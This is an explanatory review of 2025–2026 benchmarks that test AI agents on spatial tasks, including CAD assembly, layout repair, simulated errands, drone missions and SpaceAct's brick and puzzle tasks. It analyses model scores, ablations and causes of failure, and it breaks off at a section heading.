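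In larger sets of furniture, a few misplaced parts can leave many objects incomplete. Given a picture, GPT-6 Astra got 85% of table parts right but completed only 64% of the tables. For storage furniture, it got 64% of parts right and completed 20% of the pieces. If errors were independent, 85% accuracy per part would complete a five-part table only about 45% of the time. The actual completion rate for tables was higher, even though many have more than five parts, so the errors probably cluster in particular objects. In six of 148 storage pieces, the agent left every part where it had started.

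Fitting parts together is harder when the agent also has to make them. *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (2026) describes three cases in which GPT-6 Astra made several parts from engineering drawings. In the first, the parts fitted together. In another, some parts collided, and in the third, missing features and wrong dimensions made assembly impossible. The model coped when there were few parts and the drawings clearly specified how they fitted together, but had trouble with the critical dimensions of more complex assemblies.

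Skill at making parts doesn't guarantee skill at assembly either. In *CAD-from-Code* (2026), a test from November, Gemini 4 Argon was the best of six models at turning drawings into parts, scoring 0.89 out of 1, but it scored only 0.30 on assembly. GPT-6.1 Sol led on assembly with 0.69, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 0.65, although Opus pointed some connectors the wrong way and seated some parts incorrectly. There were only 13 assembly tasks, and Gemini used a different harness from the other models, so its low score may not entirely reflect its ability at assembly.

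### What tools can correct

Tools often help an agent produce a usable file without improving the fit of the parts. *RealCADBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 25 assembly tasks, alone and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. With Codex, the share of designs that ran without an error rose from 84% to 100%. But the overlap between the design's surface and the target's, where 1 is a perfect match, rose only from 0.10 to 0.12, and an AI judge's rating fell by seven points. For Claude Opus 4.8, adding the coding agent Claude Code lowered the overlap from 0.11 to 0.09.

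*VisCAD* (2026) found larger differences between harnesses. On 50 assembly tasks, an AI judge gave the paper's own harness 85 out of 100, Codex 68, and Claude Code 52, though all three produced a design at least 98% of the time. Codex and Claude Code normally run different companies' models, so the models may account for some of the difference.

More tool use doesn't necessarily mean better results. In AssemblyWorld, GPT-6 Astra completed about five times as many assemblies as GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Astra averaged 94 tool calls per task and Sol averaged 208.

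Whether a tool reports the error that needs correcting seems to matter more. BrickWright's checker reported the collisions and floating parts that made LEGO models invalid. A CAD program can return an error message when an agent's code is broken, but it returns none if the code runs and puts the peg in the wrong hole.

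## SpatialAct, SpatialWorld and MissionBench: acting in a scene seen only in part

In BuildArena and BrickBench, software gave the agents each part's exact position. Three tests published between May and July 2026 give agents pictures instead. Agents repair layouts in one, run errands in simulated homes and cities and play games in another, and fly a drone in the third. The best models fully repaired 21% of the layouts, completed 17% of the errands and games, and succeeded in 35% of the flights. These results don't include any of the leading models of late 2026.

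### Repairing a faulty layout

In *SpatialAct*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) used 333 scenes, each either a room with 5 to 15 objects or a city district with up to 20 buildings. They removed any existing faults, then used software to add new ones, such as two objects overlapping, a cupboard sticking into a wall, a building standing on a road, or an object facing the wrong way. The model receives views of each scene from directly above and from an angle.

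The test has three levels:

- Basic questions cover five abilities, including mental rotation. One asks whether building 1 would hit building 6 if it moved 6 metres west. Some of these questions use simple geometric shapes instead of rooms or buildings.
- In single-step repair, the model chooses one action that fixes an error without causing another.
- In multi-turn repair, the model has up to 30 turns to fix every error in a scene. It can move, turn or resize objects by an amount it chooses. After each turn it gets new pictures, along with the original ones and a record of its actions, and it decides when the scene is finished.

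Only the resulting layout counts, whereas in SpaceAct a moving part stops at the first thing it touches.

A repair can easily create a new error. Suppose a wardrobe overlaps a bed by 20 cm and stands 30 cm from the wall on its other side. Moving it 25 cm away from the bed fixes the overlap, but moving it 40 cm pushes it into the wall. The repair rate is the net number of errors removed divided by the number at the start, so it is negative if a model causes more errors than it fixes.

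The table gives all scores in per cent. The basic score is the plain average of the five abilities.

| Model | Basic questions | Single-step repair | Errors repaired | Scenes fully repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75 | 72 | 41.1 | 20.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75 | 66 | 20.8 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71 | 60 | 8.8 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 49 | 34 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50 | 37 | 3.2 | 0.9 |
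| GLM-5V-Turbo | 64 | 45 | −1.2 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 68 | 44 | −9.9 | 1.6 |
| People | | | 91.1 | 76.3 |

Models that answered questions about a scene well did not always act usefully in it. GPT-5.4 matched Gemini 3.1 Pro on the basic questions but repaired only half as many errors. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B got about two-thirds of the basic questions right but left the scenes worse than before, although it wrote almost nine times as much per scene as Gemini.

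### How much of the gap comes from acting

Scores drop from single-step repair to whole-scene repair partly because only complete successes count, as with the longer sequences in LEGO-Puzzles. A model with an independent 72% chance of fixing each error would fully repair about 19% of scenes with five errors, close to Gemini's 21%.

The repair rate avoids this problem because it gives credit for every error removed. Gemini's repair rate is still 31 points below its single-step score, despite having many turns to correct itself. But the sample prompt for single-step repair tells the model what is wrong, for example that building 1 stands at an odd angle near a junction, while in multi-turn repair the model also has to find the errors. So part of the gap comes from trouble seeing the errors. Liu and colleagues show one example where the model misjudges whether there is an error, and another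 where it identifies the error but chooses the wrong action.

Gemini stopped early, with errors remaining, in 57% of scenes, and GPT-5.4 did so in 79%. Gemini presumably ran out of turns in the 23% of scenes where it neither stopped early nor fixed every error. (The paper's formula for early stops would count those scenes too, but then early stops and full repairs would add up to 100%, and they add up to only 77%.) Only 29% of Gemini's turns reduced the number of errors.

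Models were best at correcting objects facing the wrong way and worst at correcting conflicts with walls and roads. Turning an object usually affects nothing else, while moving it away from a wall may require moving its neighbours too. With a larger reasoning budget, Kimi K2.5 took more turns and gave longer answers but made hardly any more repairs.

The seven human testers worked in a 3D editor where they could drag objects and look at the scene from any side, while the models had to type distances and work from two fixed views. The 50-point gap in repair rate therefore partly reflects the difference in tools. Nobody has measured how well people do with the models' commands.

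### Errands in eight simulators

An agent in SpatialAct sees the whole scene from the start, but in *SpatialWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) it sees only what is in front of it and must explore to find the rest. The test's 760 tasks run in eight simulators that share a set of commands, such as moving forward, turning, picking up objects and opening them. Three simulate homes, one simulates driving and walking in traffic, and one simulates flying through a city. Two more are versions of the home simulators in which several agents work together, and the last is a set of 3D games.

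In one task, a user says the lettuce is rotten and asks the agent to throw it away. The agent gets one picture per step, with no depth measurements, map or list of objects. If a person needed 10 actions for a task, the agent may take up to 30. Software then checks the simulator's final state, in this case whether the lettuce is in the bin.

The table shows the success rate in per cent for three of the 15 models.

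| Type of task | Tasks | GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-397B | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 350 | 14.9 | 13.1 | 11.4 |
| Work and study | 59 | 16.9 | 16.9 | 10.2 |
| Entertainment at home or in the city | 68 | 10.3 | 13.2 | 5.9 |
| Travel | 132 | 6.8 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Working with other agents | 46 | 34.8 | 19.6 | 8.7 |
| 3D games | 105 | 36.4 | 26.0 | 39.0 |
| All | 760 | 17.4 | 14.1 | 13.3 |

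The games raise the overall scores, partly because one of them, Snake, gives credit for partial progress. Snake accounts for nearly half of GPT-5's points on the games. In Block3D, where the agent must count blocks from three flat views, GPT-5 solved none of the tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 40%.

Finding and reaching things was the main obstacle. The 15 models averaged 50% on tasks that only required handling an object, such as switching on a device, but 4% on tasks that also required moving around. Handling-only tasks can make up at most about 13% of the physical tasks, because the models averaged just 7% on physical tasks overall.

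Success also depended heavily on the simulator. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved half of the tasks in VirtualHome, which simulates everyday routines. In ProcTHOR, which generates its houses automatically, 11 of the 15 models solved none of the 127 tasks. Unfamiliar floor plans could be one reason, but the tasks may also be longer. The paper is inconsistent about GPT-5, which it lists among the models that solved none but describes in a case study as completing a ProcTHOR task in 97 steps.

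### Giving up and going on too long

Gao and colleagues reviewed 100 failed attempts and found four recurring problems. Agents lost track of where they were, tried to use objects that weren't in view, stopped before the task was done, or repeated useless actions. In one attempt, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly assumed it had picked up a phone and went on to fetch a mouse. It then walked into a wall and kept trying to move forward. The researchers don't report how common each problem was.

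It does compare GPT-5 with the newer GPT-5.4, which did worse. On the 609 physical tasks for a single agent, GPT-5 succeeded 78 times and GPT-5.4 succeeded 40 times. About a third of GPT-5.4's failures came from declaring a task finished too soon, and almost half from giving up. GPT-5 rarely gave up, and in 64% of its failures it ran out of steps. When asked to turn on a laptop, GPT-5.4 stopped after two steps with the laptop still off, while GPT-5 kept trying and succeeded after 18.

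GPT-5.4 therefore scored low partly because it stopped looking too soon, and telling it to keep looking might raise its score without improving its spatial ability. But persistence isn't enough for most of these tasks, since GPT-5 still failed 87% of them.

There is no human score, although people solved every task while preparing the test.

### Flying a mission

MissionBench has 120 missions for a simulated drone, set in suburbs, a city, a forest and a savannah. Navaratnarajah, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran 22 models three times on each of 30 missions for the main results in *Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents*. They set aside most of the other missions for future training experiments.

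Each mission starts with one instruction, such as reporting a car's number plate. The target is at least partly visible in the first picture, but too far away or at too poor an angle to complete the mission from there. Before each command, the agent receives its three latest pictures and a list of its past actions. It can then, for example, fly 20 metres forward or turn 30 degrees left. A single command can move it any distance up to a quarter of the way from the start to where a human pilot finished. The agent can give up to 20 commands per mission, or 50 on patrols.

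What counts as success depends on the mission:

- In reporting missions, the agent must give the right information, wherever it ends up.
- In inspection missions, it must finish within 5 metres of the human pilot's final position and within 15 degrees of the pilot's direction.
- In manipulation missions, such as dropping a package next to a tent, it must also carry out the action.
- In patrol missions, its route must overlap sufficiently with the pilot's.

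Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the models, succeeding in 34.8% of attempts. Gemini Robotics 1.6, a model made for robots, reached 32.2%, and the open model Gemma 4 31B reached 26.7%. Most other models stayed below 10%, including Claude Opus 4.6 (3.3%) and GPT-5.4 (2.0%). Three people flying with a keyboard succeeded in 84.4% of attempts. Two others, limited to the same commands and pictures as the models, succeeded in 70.0%.

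The second figure is a fairer comparison with the models. If the two groups of people were equally skilled, the interface accounts for about 14 points of the 50-point gap between Gemini and the keyboard pilots. None of these figures is precise, because there were so few people and missions, and Gemini's success rate varied considerably between runs.

| Type of mission | Missions | Gemini 3.1 Pro (%) | People, models' interface (%) | People, keyboard (%) |
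|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 17 | 48 | 89 | 92 |
| Inspection | 7 | 19 | 46 | 71 |
| Manipulation | 3 | 0 | 60 | 67 |
| Patrol | 3 | 33 | 17 | 89 |

### Where the flights went wrong

In manipulation missions, Gemini covered 86% of the distance to the target on average but never completed one. Over all missions, it made 73% progress. People using the same interface made 79% progress but succeeded twice as often. This suggests that Gemini usually headed for roughly the right place and failed most of its missions near the end.

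The paper breaks down failures for two weaker models. GPT-5.4 most often failed by drifting or flying back and forth until it ran out of commands, which happened in 37% of cases, compared with 7% for Gemini 3 Flash. In 29% of cases, Gemini 3 Flash reached the target but didn't finish the job, for example because it misidentified an animal. In another 24%, it ended in the wrong position or facing the wrong way, and in 14% it declared the mission complete too early. The categories add up to only 76% for GPT-5.4 and 83% for Gemini 3 Flash, so some attempts are unexplained.

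Navaratnarajah and colleagues also tested whether poor perception could explain the results. They showed the models the opening images of ten missions and asked them to mark the target and estimate its distance. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the best distance estimates but succeeded in very few missions. Across all 22 models, accuracy in marking the target correlated only moderately with progress (0.46). The researchers conclude that perception is necessary but probably not the main bottleneck.

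The evidence for this is weak. Several models' marks, including those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, overlapped with the target by 2% or less. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro covered more than half the distance in actual missions, which is unlikely for a model that couldn't see the target, so it may have given its coordinates in a different format. The opening picture also shows the target from far away, while many missions fail close to it, where the agent has to read a sign or judge its own position to within a few metres.

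### When an agent doesn't need the pictures

*EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) repeated its tests without images and showed that agents do not always need the pictures a test supplies. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Set of tasks | GPT-4o, with images | GPT-4o, without | GPT-4o mini, with images | GPT-4o mini, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household (EB-ALFRED) | 56.3 | 58.0 | 24.0 | 31.3 |
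| Household (EB-Habitat) | 59.0 | 56.0 | 32.7 | 36.7 |
| Navigation | 57.7 | 17.4 | 32.8 | 8.3 |
| Robot arm | 28.9 | 16.2 | 4.8 | 6.6 |

In the household tasks, the agents gave high-level commands such as "find an apple", and the simulator handled the searching and walking. An agent that knows what a fridge is for can plan how to put a chilled apple on the table without seeing the kitchen: find the apple, pick it up, find the fridge, open it, put the apple in, close the door, and later take the apple out and bring it to the table.

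The text supplies much of the information that common knowledge doesn't. If the agent forgets to open the fridge, the simulator reports that the action failed and may give the reason. The agent also gets ten worked examples and a list of permitted commands that depends on the objects in the scene. On the basic EB-ALFRED tasks, removing the feedback lowered GPT-4o's success rate by 10 percentage points. Removing the examples lowered it from 64% to around 40%, so the text mattered more than the pictures.

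For navigation, the agent had to choose each movement itself, and it couldn't infer from common knowledge whether the laptop was to its left or right. The robot-arm tasks fall in between because the agent received estimated object positions as text. The averages for the household tasks hide a large effect on EB-Habitat's longest tasks, where GPT-4o fell from 64% to 36% without images. On some of the other groups, it did slightly better without them.

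GPT-4o is outdated, but newer models can rely on the same shortcuts. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) blanked out every description of what the agent observed in ALFWorld, a set of household games played in text. The strongest of six open models still solved 75% of games it hadn't seen before. It could follow a fixed search routine and learn from the list of permitted actions whether the object was there.

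*ACE-Brain-0.7* (2026) shows that a model can break a task into steps mostly from knowledge of how people usually do it, but relies much more on images to judge whether a step is complete, because that depends on what has just happened. Without images, a model trained on such tasks lost only 1.5 points on the first skill but 25.3 points on the second.

### Which of the three tests prevents this

MissionBench guards most directly against agents succeeding without searching the scene. Its missions start at positions from which the agent can't read the answer, and knowing what number plates look like doesn't reveal the number on a particular plate. The agent also gets no list of objects or their positions. A program that gave random commands completed none of the missions.

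SpatialAct's multi-turn repair offers similar protection because software selects which objects to misplace. An agent may have learned that wardrobes belong against walls, but it needs the pictures to identify which wardrobe is inside a wall. The single-step questions offer less protection because their prompts can name the fault.

Knowledge of everyday routines is more likely to help agents in SpatialWorld. The benchmark withholds the object lists and positions that helped in EmbodiedBench, but many of its household tasks still follow a familiar routine. Agents score much higher on tasks that need no searching, as one would expect if they relied partly on such knowledge, though those tasks are also shorter. SpatialWorld includes games partly to remove these clues, since knowing everyday routines doesn't help an agent count the blocks in a pile.

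None of the three papers reports a run without images, so it is unconfirmed how well these protections work. Other tests show that such a check is practical. In *AsgardBench* (2026), images more than doubled the success rate of all but the weakest models. In *SCOPER* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed 6.1% of tasks when every image was black, about 15% of its normal success rate. Models could still infer some of the right actions from the instruction, but not which object to use or whether an action had worked.

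### Results from later models

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the strongest model in SpatialAct and MissionBench, and GPT-5 was the strongest in SpatialWorld. Nobody appears to have published results for later models on any of the three. The project page of Liu and colleagues lists only the original seven models, and the *SpatialWorld* page lists only the original 15.

Scores on comparable tests suggest that the mid-2026 results are already out of date. In *Mine Odyssey* (2026), agents make long journeys with several stops through a world of blocks. GPT-6 Astra completed 85.6% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 73.9%, 23 points more than its predecessor, Claude Opus 5. Shi and colleagues report an even higher success rate for Claude Opus 5.5 in SpaceAct.

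Progress has been less even where an agent has to finish a physical action. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 completed 87 of 182 tasks that involved handling objects. When it controlled a simulated human body that had to find a seat and sit down, the model got within 20 cm of the seat in four of eight attempts but never sat.

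## SpaceAct: moving and building by sight, with the causes of failure separated

When a drone ends a mission in the wrong place, the agent may have misjudged a distance, chosen a bad route or given the wrong command. Liu and colleagues found a gap between answering questions and acting in SpatialAct, but the cause was hard to isolate because an agent repairing a layout has to see, plan and move at once. Shi and colleagues released SpaceAct on 29 October 2026. They repeated some of its tasks after giving the agent a correct plan, and again after giving it both the plan and exact positions. For the three leading models, the plan alone did not change the number of collisions, but adding exact positions almost eliminated them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 93% of the tasks without either kind of help.

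### One turn of a task

The scenes are made of toy bricks and mechanical puzzles. At each turn, the agent receives a picture taken from where it last placed the camera. The picture includes rulers, but the agent gets no coordinates for any object.

The agent needs some geometry to read a ruler, because a part in mid-air appears to line up with the wrong mark on the floor. If the line of sight slopes down at 45 degrees, a part held three studs above the floor appears level with a mark three studs behind it. To correct for this, the agent needs the part's height, which it can read by moving the camera to the side.

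The agent then writes its reasoning, a note to itself and up to five actions. It can move the camera, shift a part by any distance, turn it by any angle or place a brick. It sees only the last ten turns of text and the last two pictures, so it has to keep anything older in the note. The simulated clock stops while the model thinks. If the scene contains moving objects, the agent gets five pictures taken a quarter of a second apart so it can estimate speeds.

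The simulator carries out the actions in order. It moves each part in tiny steps and checks for collisions and, where relevant, for balance and overloaded joints. At the first violation, the part stops and the simulator skips the remaining actions. The left half of the next picture then shows the moment of failure, with the offending part in magenta and the obstacle in bright blue, and the right half shows the current scene. The agent has 100 turns to finish.

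### One task from each category

SpaceAct has 36 kinds of task in six categories. These are examples:

- Construction: build a bridge across a gorge 16 studs wide, between two slender piers, that can carry a moving load of at least 1.8 kg.
- Puzzles: guide two balls through a maze inside an opaque cube by turning the whole cube 90 degrees at a time.
- Continuous manipulation: pass a shape made of small cubes through up to three walls. Each wall has holes that look suitable but don't fit, including mirror images of the right one.
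- Assembly and packing: turn several such shapes and pack them into an opaque box whose lower layers are out of sight, leaving out mirror-image pieces that don't belong.
- Multi-view perception: count the bricks in an irregular pile without raising the camera above 40 degrees. Some columns are hidden, and the agent must infer them from the bricks they support, like the hidden yellow block in the five-block example.
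- Timing and mechanisms: read a required speed from a board in the scene, build a gear train across two walls and turn the crank to test it.

Each kind of task has three versions, which makes 108 tasks. The main comparison uses 44 of them, one from each kind plus an extra-hard version of eight kinds. Programs confirmed that every task has a solution.

### Scoring a run

A solved task earns

S = 40 + 60 × √(R/M) × 0.88^C × (R/T)^(1/4)

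where R is the number of moves in the reference solution, M the number the agent used, C the number of collisions and T the number of turns. Neither ratio can exceed 1, and R counts as at least 3 in the last factor. Camera moves don't count towards M, but they do use up turns. An unsolved task earns 35 × P × 0.92^C, where P is the largest share of the task the agent completed.

In one run, GPT-6 Astra passed a shape through the walls in 17 moves, compared with 14 in the reference solution. It collided once and took 71 turns. The factors for moves, collisions and turns are √(14/17) = 0.907, 0.88 and (14/71)^(1/4) = 0.666. Their product is 0.532, so the score is 40 + 60 × 0.532, or about 72.

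Most of the lost points came from the number of turns. The run would have scored 88 without the deduction for turns, but only 76 without the collision. The agent's 17 moves took at most 17 turns, so it must have spent more than 50 turns just looking. The score therefore depends on efficiency as well as ability, and a cautious agent can solve a task and still lose a quarter of the points.

The three construction tasks that end in a load test count only towards the success rate.

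### Results for ten models

The table gives success rates in per cent, with the number of tasks in brackets. The last column shows the average number of collisions per task.

| Model | Score | All (44) | Construction (6) | Puzzles (7) | Manipulation (11) | Assembly (4) | Perception (3) | Timing, mechanisms (13) | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.1 | 93.2 | 100 | 86 | 91 | 75 | 100 | 100 | 1.8 |
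| GPT-6 Astra | 65.0 | 84.1 | 83 | 86 | 64 | 100 | 100 | 92 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 42.1 | 65.9 | 50 | 57 | 64 | 75 | 33 | 85 | 12.1 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 29.0 | 43.2 | 17 | 71 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 85 | 14.7 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 24.7 | 38.6 | 33 | 57 | 18 | 25 | 0 | 62 | 16.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 21.5 | 36.4 | 17 | 29 | 27 | 50 | 0 | 62 | 21.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.5 | 31.8 | 17 | 57 | 9 | 25 | 0 | 54 | 17.9 |
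| Kimi K3 | 10.4 | 15.9 | 17 | 29 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 23 | 27.7 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 6.1 | 6.8 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 25.1 |
| Step 5 Preview | 4.8 | 6.8 | 33 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 23.8 |
| Random actions | 3.2 | 6.8 | 17 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | not given |

The seven models below the top three solved 25.6% of the tasks on average, and the two weakest solved no more of them than the program that picked permitted actions at random.

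Multi-view perception and continuous manipulation had the lowest average success rates, 23% and 29%. Both require the agent to work out exact shapes and distances from pictures. But the top two models solved all three perception tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 10 of the 11 manipulation tasks. Manipulation was GPT-6 Astra's weakest category, accounting for four of its seven failures.

Using more turns and tokens didn't produce better results. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 16 turns per task, GPT-6 Astra 37, and Step 5 Preview 86. GPT-6 Astra used the fewest tokens of the ten models, about 290,000 per task, compared with 2.45 million for Step 5 Preview.

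Claude Opus 5.5 solved every task it finished. It didn't finish three tasks because the server kept returning errors or empty responses. Shi and colleagues abandoned those runs after repeated attempts and scored them as zero. Without them, the model's average score would be about 85. One of the three tasks is the maze, which none of the other nine models solved, so Claude Opus 5.5 might have failed it anyway.

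The server errors may also have helped Claude slightly. The team restarted a run from scratch after six failed calls in a row, and counted only the final complete run. Runs that go badly last longer and have more chances to hit an error, so restarts could favour runs that went well. Claude needed restarts on 17 tasks, and every other model needed them on at most six.

Each model attempted each of the 44 tasks once. If the tasks were a random sample of similar ones, GPT-6 Astra's true success rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 92%, and the differences between the models in fourth to seventh place could easily be luck. The order of the top three looks more reliable. Those three models repeated several tasks twice more. On the four tasks where every run finished, Claude averaged 98, GPT-6 Astra 84 and Gemini 49, and the order was the same each time.

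Shi and colleagues didn't test any people. Their other comparison is a program that replays known solutions, which shows that the tasks are possible but not how hard a person would find them. In one manipulation task, most people would probably find it slow and awkward to free two interlocking hearts by typing distances and angles.

### A correct plan, then exact positions

To find out what held the models back, the team repeated eight tasks with extra help. Four involve continuous manipulation, two involve fitting or packing pieces, and the other two are the maze and the gear train.

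In one condition, the agent gets a correct plan of which turns to make and which regions to pass through, but must work out the distances itself. In the other, it also gets a rough description of the scene's layout and, at every step, the exact position and orientation of the part it is moving. It still sees the pictures and chooses every action. The team also tested four weaker models, ranked fifth to eighth in the table above (Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro down to Kimi K3).

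| Models | Help given | Score | Solved (%) | Collisions per task | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top three | none | 65.1 | 82 | 5.2 | 37 |
| Top three | plan | 80.3 | 95 | 5.2 | 17 |
| Top three | plan and positions | 96.6 | 100 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Four weaker | none | 10.9 | 19 | 21.5 | 80 |
| Four weaker | plan | 35.3 | 44 | 28.0 | 63 |
| Four weaker | plan and positions | 81.8 | 91 | 4.6 | 17 |

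Giving the top three models the plan closed 44% of the gap between their normal score and 100, and giving them both the plan and the positions closed 90%. The weaker models collided more often when they had the plan, presumably because they moved towards a known goal without knowing exactly where things were. Shi and colleagues conclude that once an agent has a plan, the main obstacle is 3D grounding, meaning recovering positions from pictures.

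The success rates support this less clearly than the scores do. The top three models succeeded in 18 of 22 attempts without help, 21 with the plan, and all 22 with positions as well. The table leaves out two of Claude's tasks because of server errors. The plan accounts for three of the four extra successes, while exact positions mostly made solutions shorter and cleaner. Without help, GPT-6 Astra failed only one of the eight tasks, the maze, which it solved once it had the plan.

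The average also doesn't show how little help the best of the three models needed. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95.7 normally, 91.2 with the plan and 98.8 with positions. The drop with the plan may be chance, or the model may have used extra moves following a route it hadn't planned itself. Gemini 4 Argon rose from 36.3 to 62.6 with the plan and 95.3 with positions, so it accounts for much of the average improvement.

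The four weaker models succeeded in 6 of 32 attempts without help, 14 with the plan, and 29 with both the plan and positions. About 90% of the points they gained from the plan came from the maze and the gear train, on which all four then scored 100. On the other six tasks, the plan raised their average score by only 3.1 points, from about 11 to 14. Adding positions raised that average to about 76, assuming the maze and the gear train stayed at 100.

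The main obstacle therefore depends on the task. In the maze, each action is a quarter turn, so an agent that knows the right sequence needs to measure little else. In the manipulation tasks, an agent can know the right route and still collide with the wall. A test with more mazes would have made planning look like the bigger problem. Xu and colleagues' conclusion in SpatialBench that models perceive well but plan poorly can't hold for spatial tasks in general either.

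The models also don't seem to have solved the planning puzzles just by remembering them. Seven of the ten solved a puzzle in which cars must slide aside to clear an exit, and six solved a version in which one car could move in only one direction. But the original puzzle is well known, and the models may still have used memorised patterns to solve the altered one.

### What exact positions replace

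Exact positions help the agent move parts and correct errors, as well as see where things are. If the centre of a hole is 12 studs from the origin and the part is at 9.35, the agent only has to subtract to find that it must move the part 2.65 studs. After the move, it reads the new position and corrects any error in the same way. Without the numbers, it must judge from a picture whether the part moved as intended, and in which direction it is still off. With exact positions, the agent also doesn't have to decide where to put the camera.

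The experiment has no condition in which agents get exact positions but no plan, so it doesn't show how much of what looks like poor planning is caused by poor perception. Some agents might have found the plan themselves if they had known the exact positions.

Collisions fell partly because runs were shorter. The top three models had about 0.31 collisions per turn with the plan alone and about 0.09 with exact positions added, a drop of 70% per turn compared with 90% per task. For the four weaker models, collisions fell by about 38% per turn and 84% per task. Even with exact positions, these four hit something roughly every fourth turn.

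### Without pictures or a movable camera

Shi and colleagues also removed the images from five tasks. The average score of the top three models fell from 73.9 to 17.7, but their success rate fell only from 87% to 53%. Without images, the models often found their way by colliding with things, with 33.5 collisions per task instead of 3.6. When a part hits a wall, the text feedback normally includes how far it moved, so an agent can measure the distance to an obstacle by moving until it stops.

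Without pictures, the models still succeeded in 78% of attempts on the bridge, the walls with holes and a task in which the agent guides a C-shaped ring along a wire, compared with 89% with pictures. On the sliding cars and a sculpture that must stay balanced on a pivot while the agent builds it, success fell from 83% with pictures to 17% without them, because a collision reveals one obstacle but not the layout of the whole scene.

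The score exaggerates the loss, since 33 collisions remove almost 99% of the 60 points available above the minimum for a solved task. The success rate also shows that a closed-loop test can let agents succeed without the pictures. Agents without pictures relied on common knowledge and text about the scene in EmbodiedBench, but here they could use touch.

On eight tasks with many hidden parts, fixing the camera in its starting position lowered the top three models' score from 58.3 to 37.8 and their success rate from 68% to 47%. Collisions hardly changed. Five of the 19 attempts improved, perhaps because the agents wasted fewer turns looking.

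Other changes had smaller effects. Limiting the agents to one move per turn instead of up to five raised the top three models' average by two points, so acting several times between pictures wasn't much of a handicap. Removing the written note lowered the average of all seven models from 31.8 to 29.5.

### Harder views of the same task

More evidence comes from the eight kinds of task with an extra-hard version. In six of them, this version keeps the same solution but makes the scene harder to read or the commands harder to give. For example, panels may hide part of the scene, the track may be at an angle to the grid, or the agent may have to give directions relative to the part it is holding.

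The ten models succeeded in 22 of 60 attempts at the ordinary versions and 12 of 60 at the harder ones. All 12 successes came from the top three models. In the two remaining kinds of task, the harder version changed the physics without telling the agent, for instance by tilting a sheet of ice slightly. Scores there were nearly the same for both versions, at 46.5 and 46.6, so the agents could apparently detect such changes by trying things out.

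The team also tested the top three models with some of these difficulties added one at a time. Rotating the track or target board lowered the score by 12.5 points, replacing part of the view with a half-size drawing lowered it by 10.3, and hiding part of the scene behind panels lowered it by 10.2. But when the agents had to give directions along the part's own axes, their score rose by 5.6 points. In the task with interlocking hearts, those axes happen to line up with the turn the agent has to make. With 3 to 15 attempts per change, these figures are rough, but they suggest that converting between directions is a large part of the difficulty.

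### Repeated collisions and other failures

After a collision, the agent sees a picture marking exactly which parts touched. Yet depending on the model, 44% to 71% of turns with a collision were followed by another collision on the next turn. Removing the picture raised collisions by 59% on average, so it helped to some extent, but the score fell by only 1.5 points.

A high repeated-collision rate doesn't always mean an agent is performing poorly. Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 52%, compared with 44% for GPT-6 Astra, but Claude had fewer collisions overall and solved more tasks. An agent may also touch an obstacle several times on purpose to find its edge.

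A program sorted 227 failed attempts by what the agent did:

| Type of failure | Rule | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled | none of the other rules applies | 30 |
| Collision loop | collisions in at least 40% of turns | 24 |
| Observation loop | at least 60% of actions are camera moves | 22 |
| Near miss | at least three-quarters of the task done | 10 |
| Early stop | the agent gives up within 60 turns | 7 |
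| Irreversible mistake | for example, a wrong final answer | 6 |

The two kinds of loop add up to 46%, but this share ranges from 26% to 62% with other reasonable thresholds. It was 60% in continuous manipulation. At least nine in ten of the failures come from the seven weaker models, since GPT-6 Astra failed only seven tasks, Gemini failed 15, and Claude's three abandoned runs aren't included.

These labels describe behaviour, and the same behaviour can have different causes. An agent that keeps moving the camera may be unable to read the scene, or may have read it correctly but not know what to try. In tasks that involve building a mechanism, such as the gear train, 12 of 14 failures were stalls without a loop. Shi and colleagues attribute these to trouble with design, which fits the finding that the weaker models built the gear train perfectly once they had the plan.

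### Two agents and a hidden wire

In one task, the agent must move a ring along a twisting wire behind a screen. The camera can't move. A window shows the wire's shadow from above, and a rotated mirror shows it from the side. The agent has to learn the rest from collisions, each of which reveals where the wire is.

Claude Opus 5.5 and Qwen 3.8 Max both used blocked moves to locate the wire. Claude combined the contacts into an increasingly accurate estimate of the wire's path and finished in 34 turns, with 15 collisions. Qwen got 46% of the way and collided 93 times. It had reversed the rule for what a contact means and read the shadow's slope backwards, so new contacts didn't correct its estimate of the path.

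Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to how precisely the two models saw the scene. The slope error fits that explanation, but getting the contact rule backwards looks more like a reasoning mistake. An agent can also make substantial progress and still score low. Qwen got almost halfway, which alone would have earned it 16 points, but its 93 collisions reduced its score to less than a hundredth of a point.

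### Other ways to separate seeing from planning

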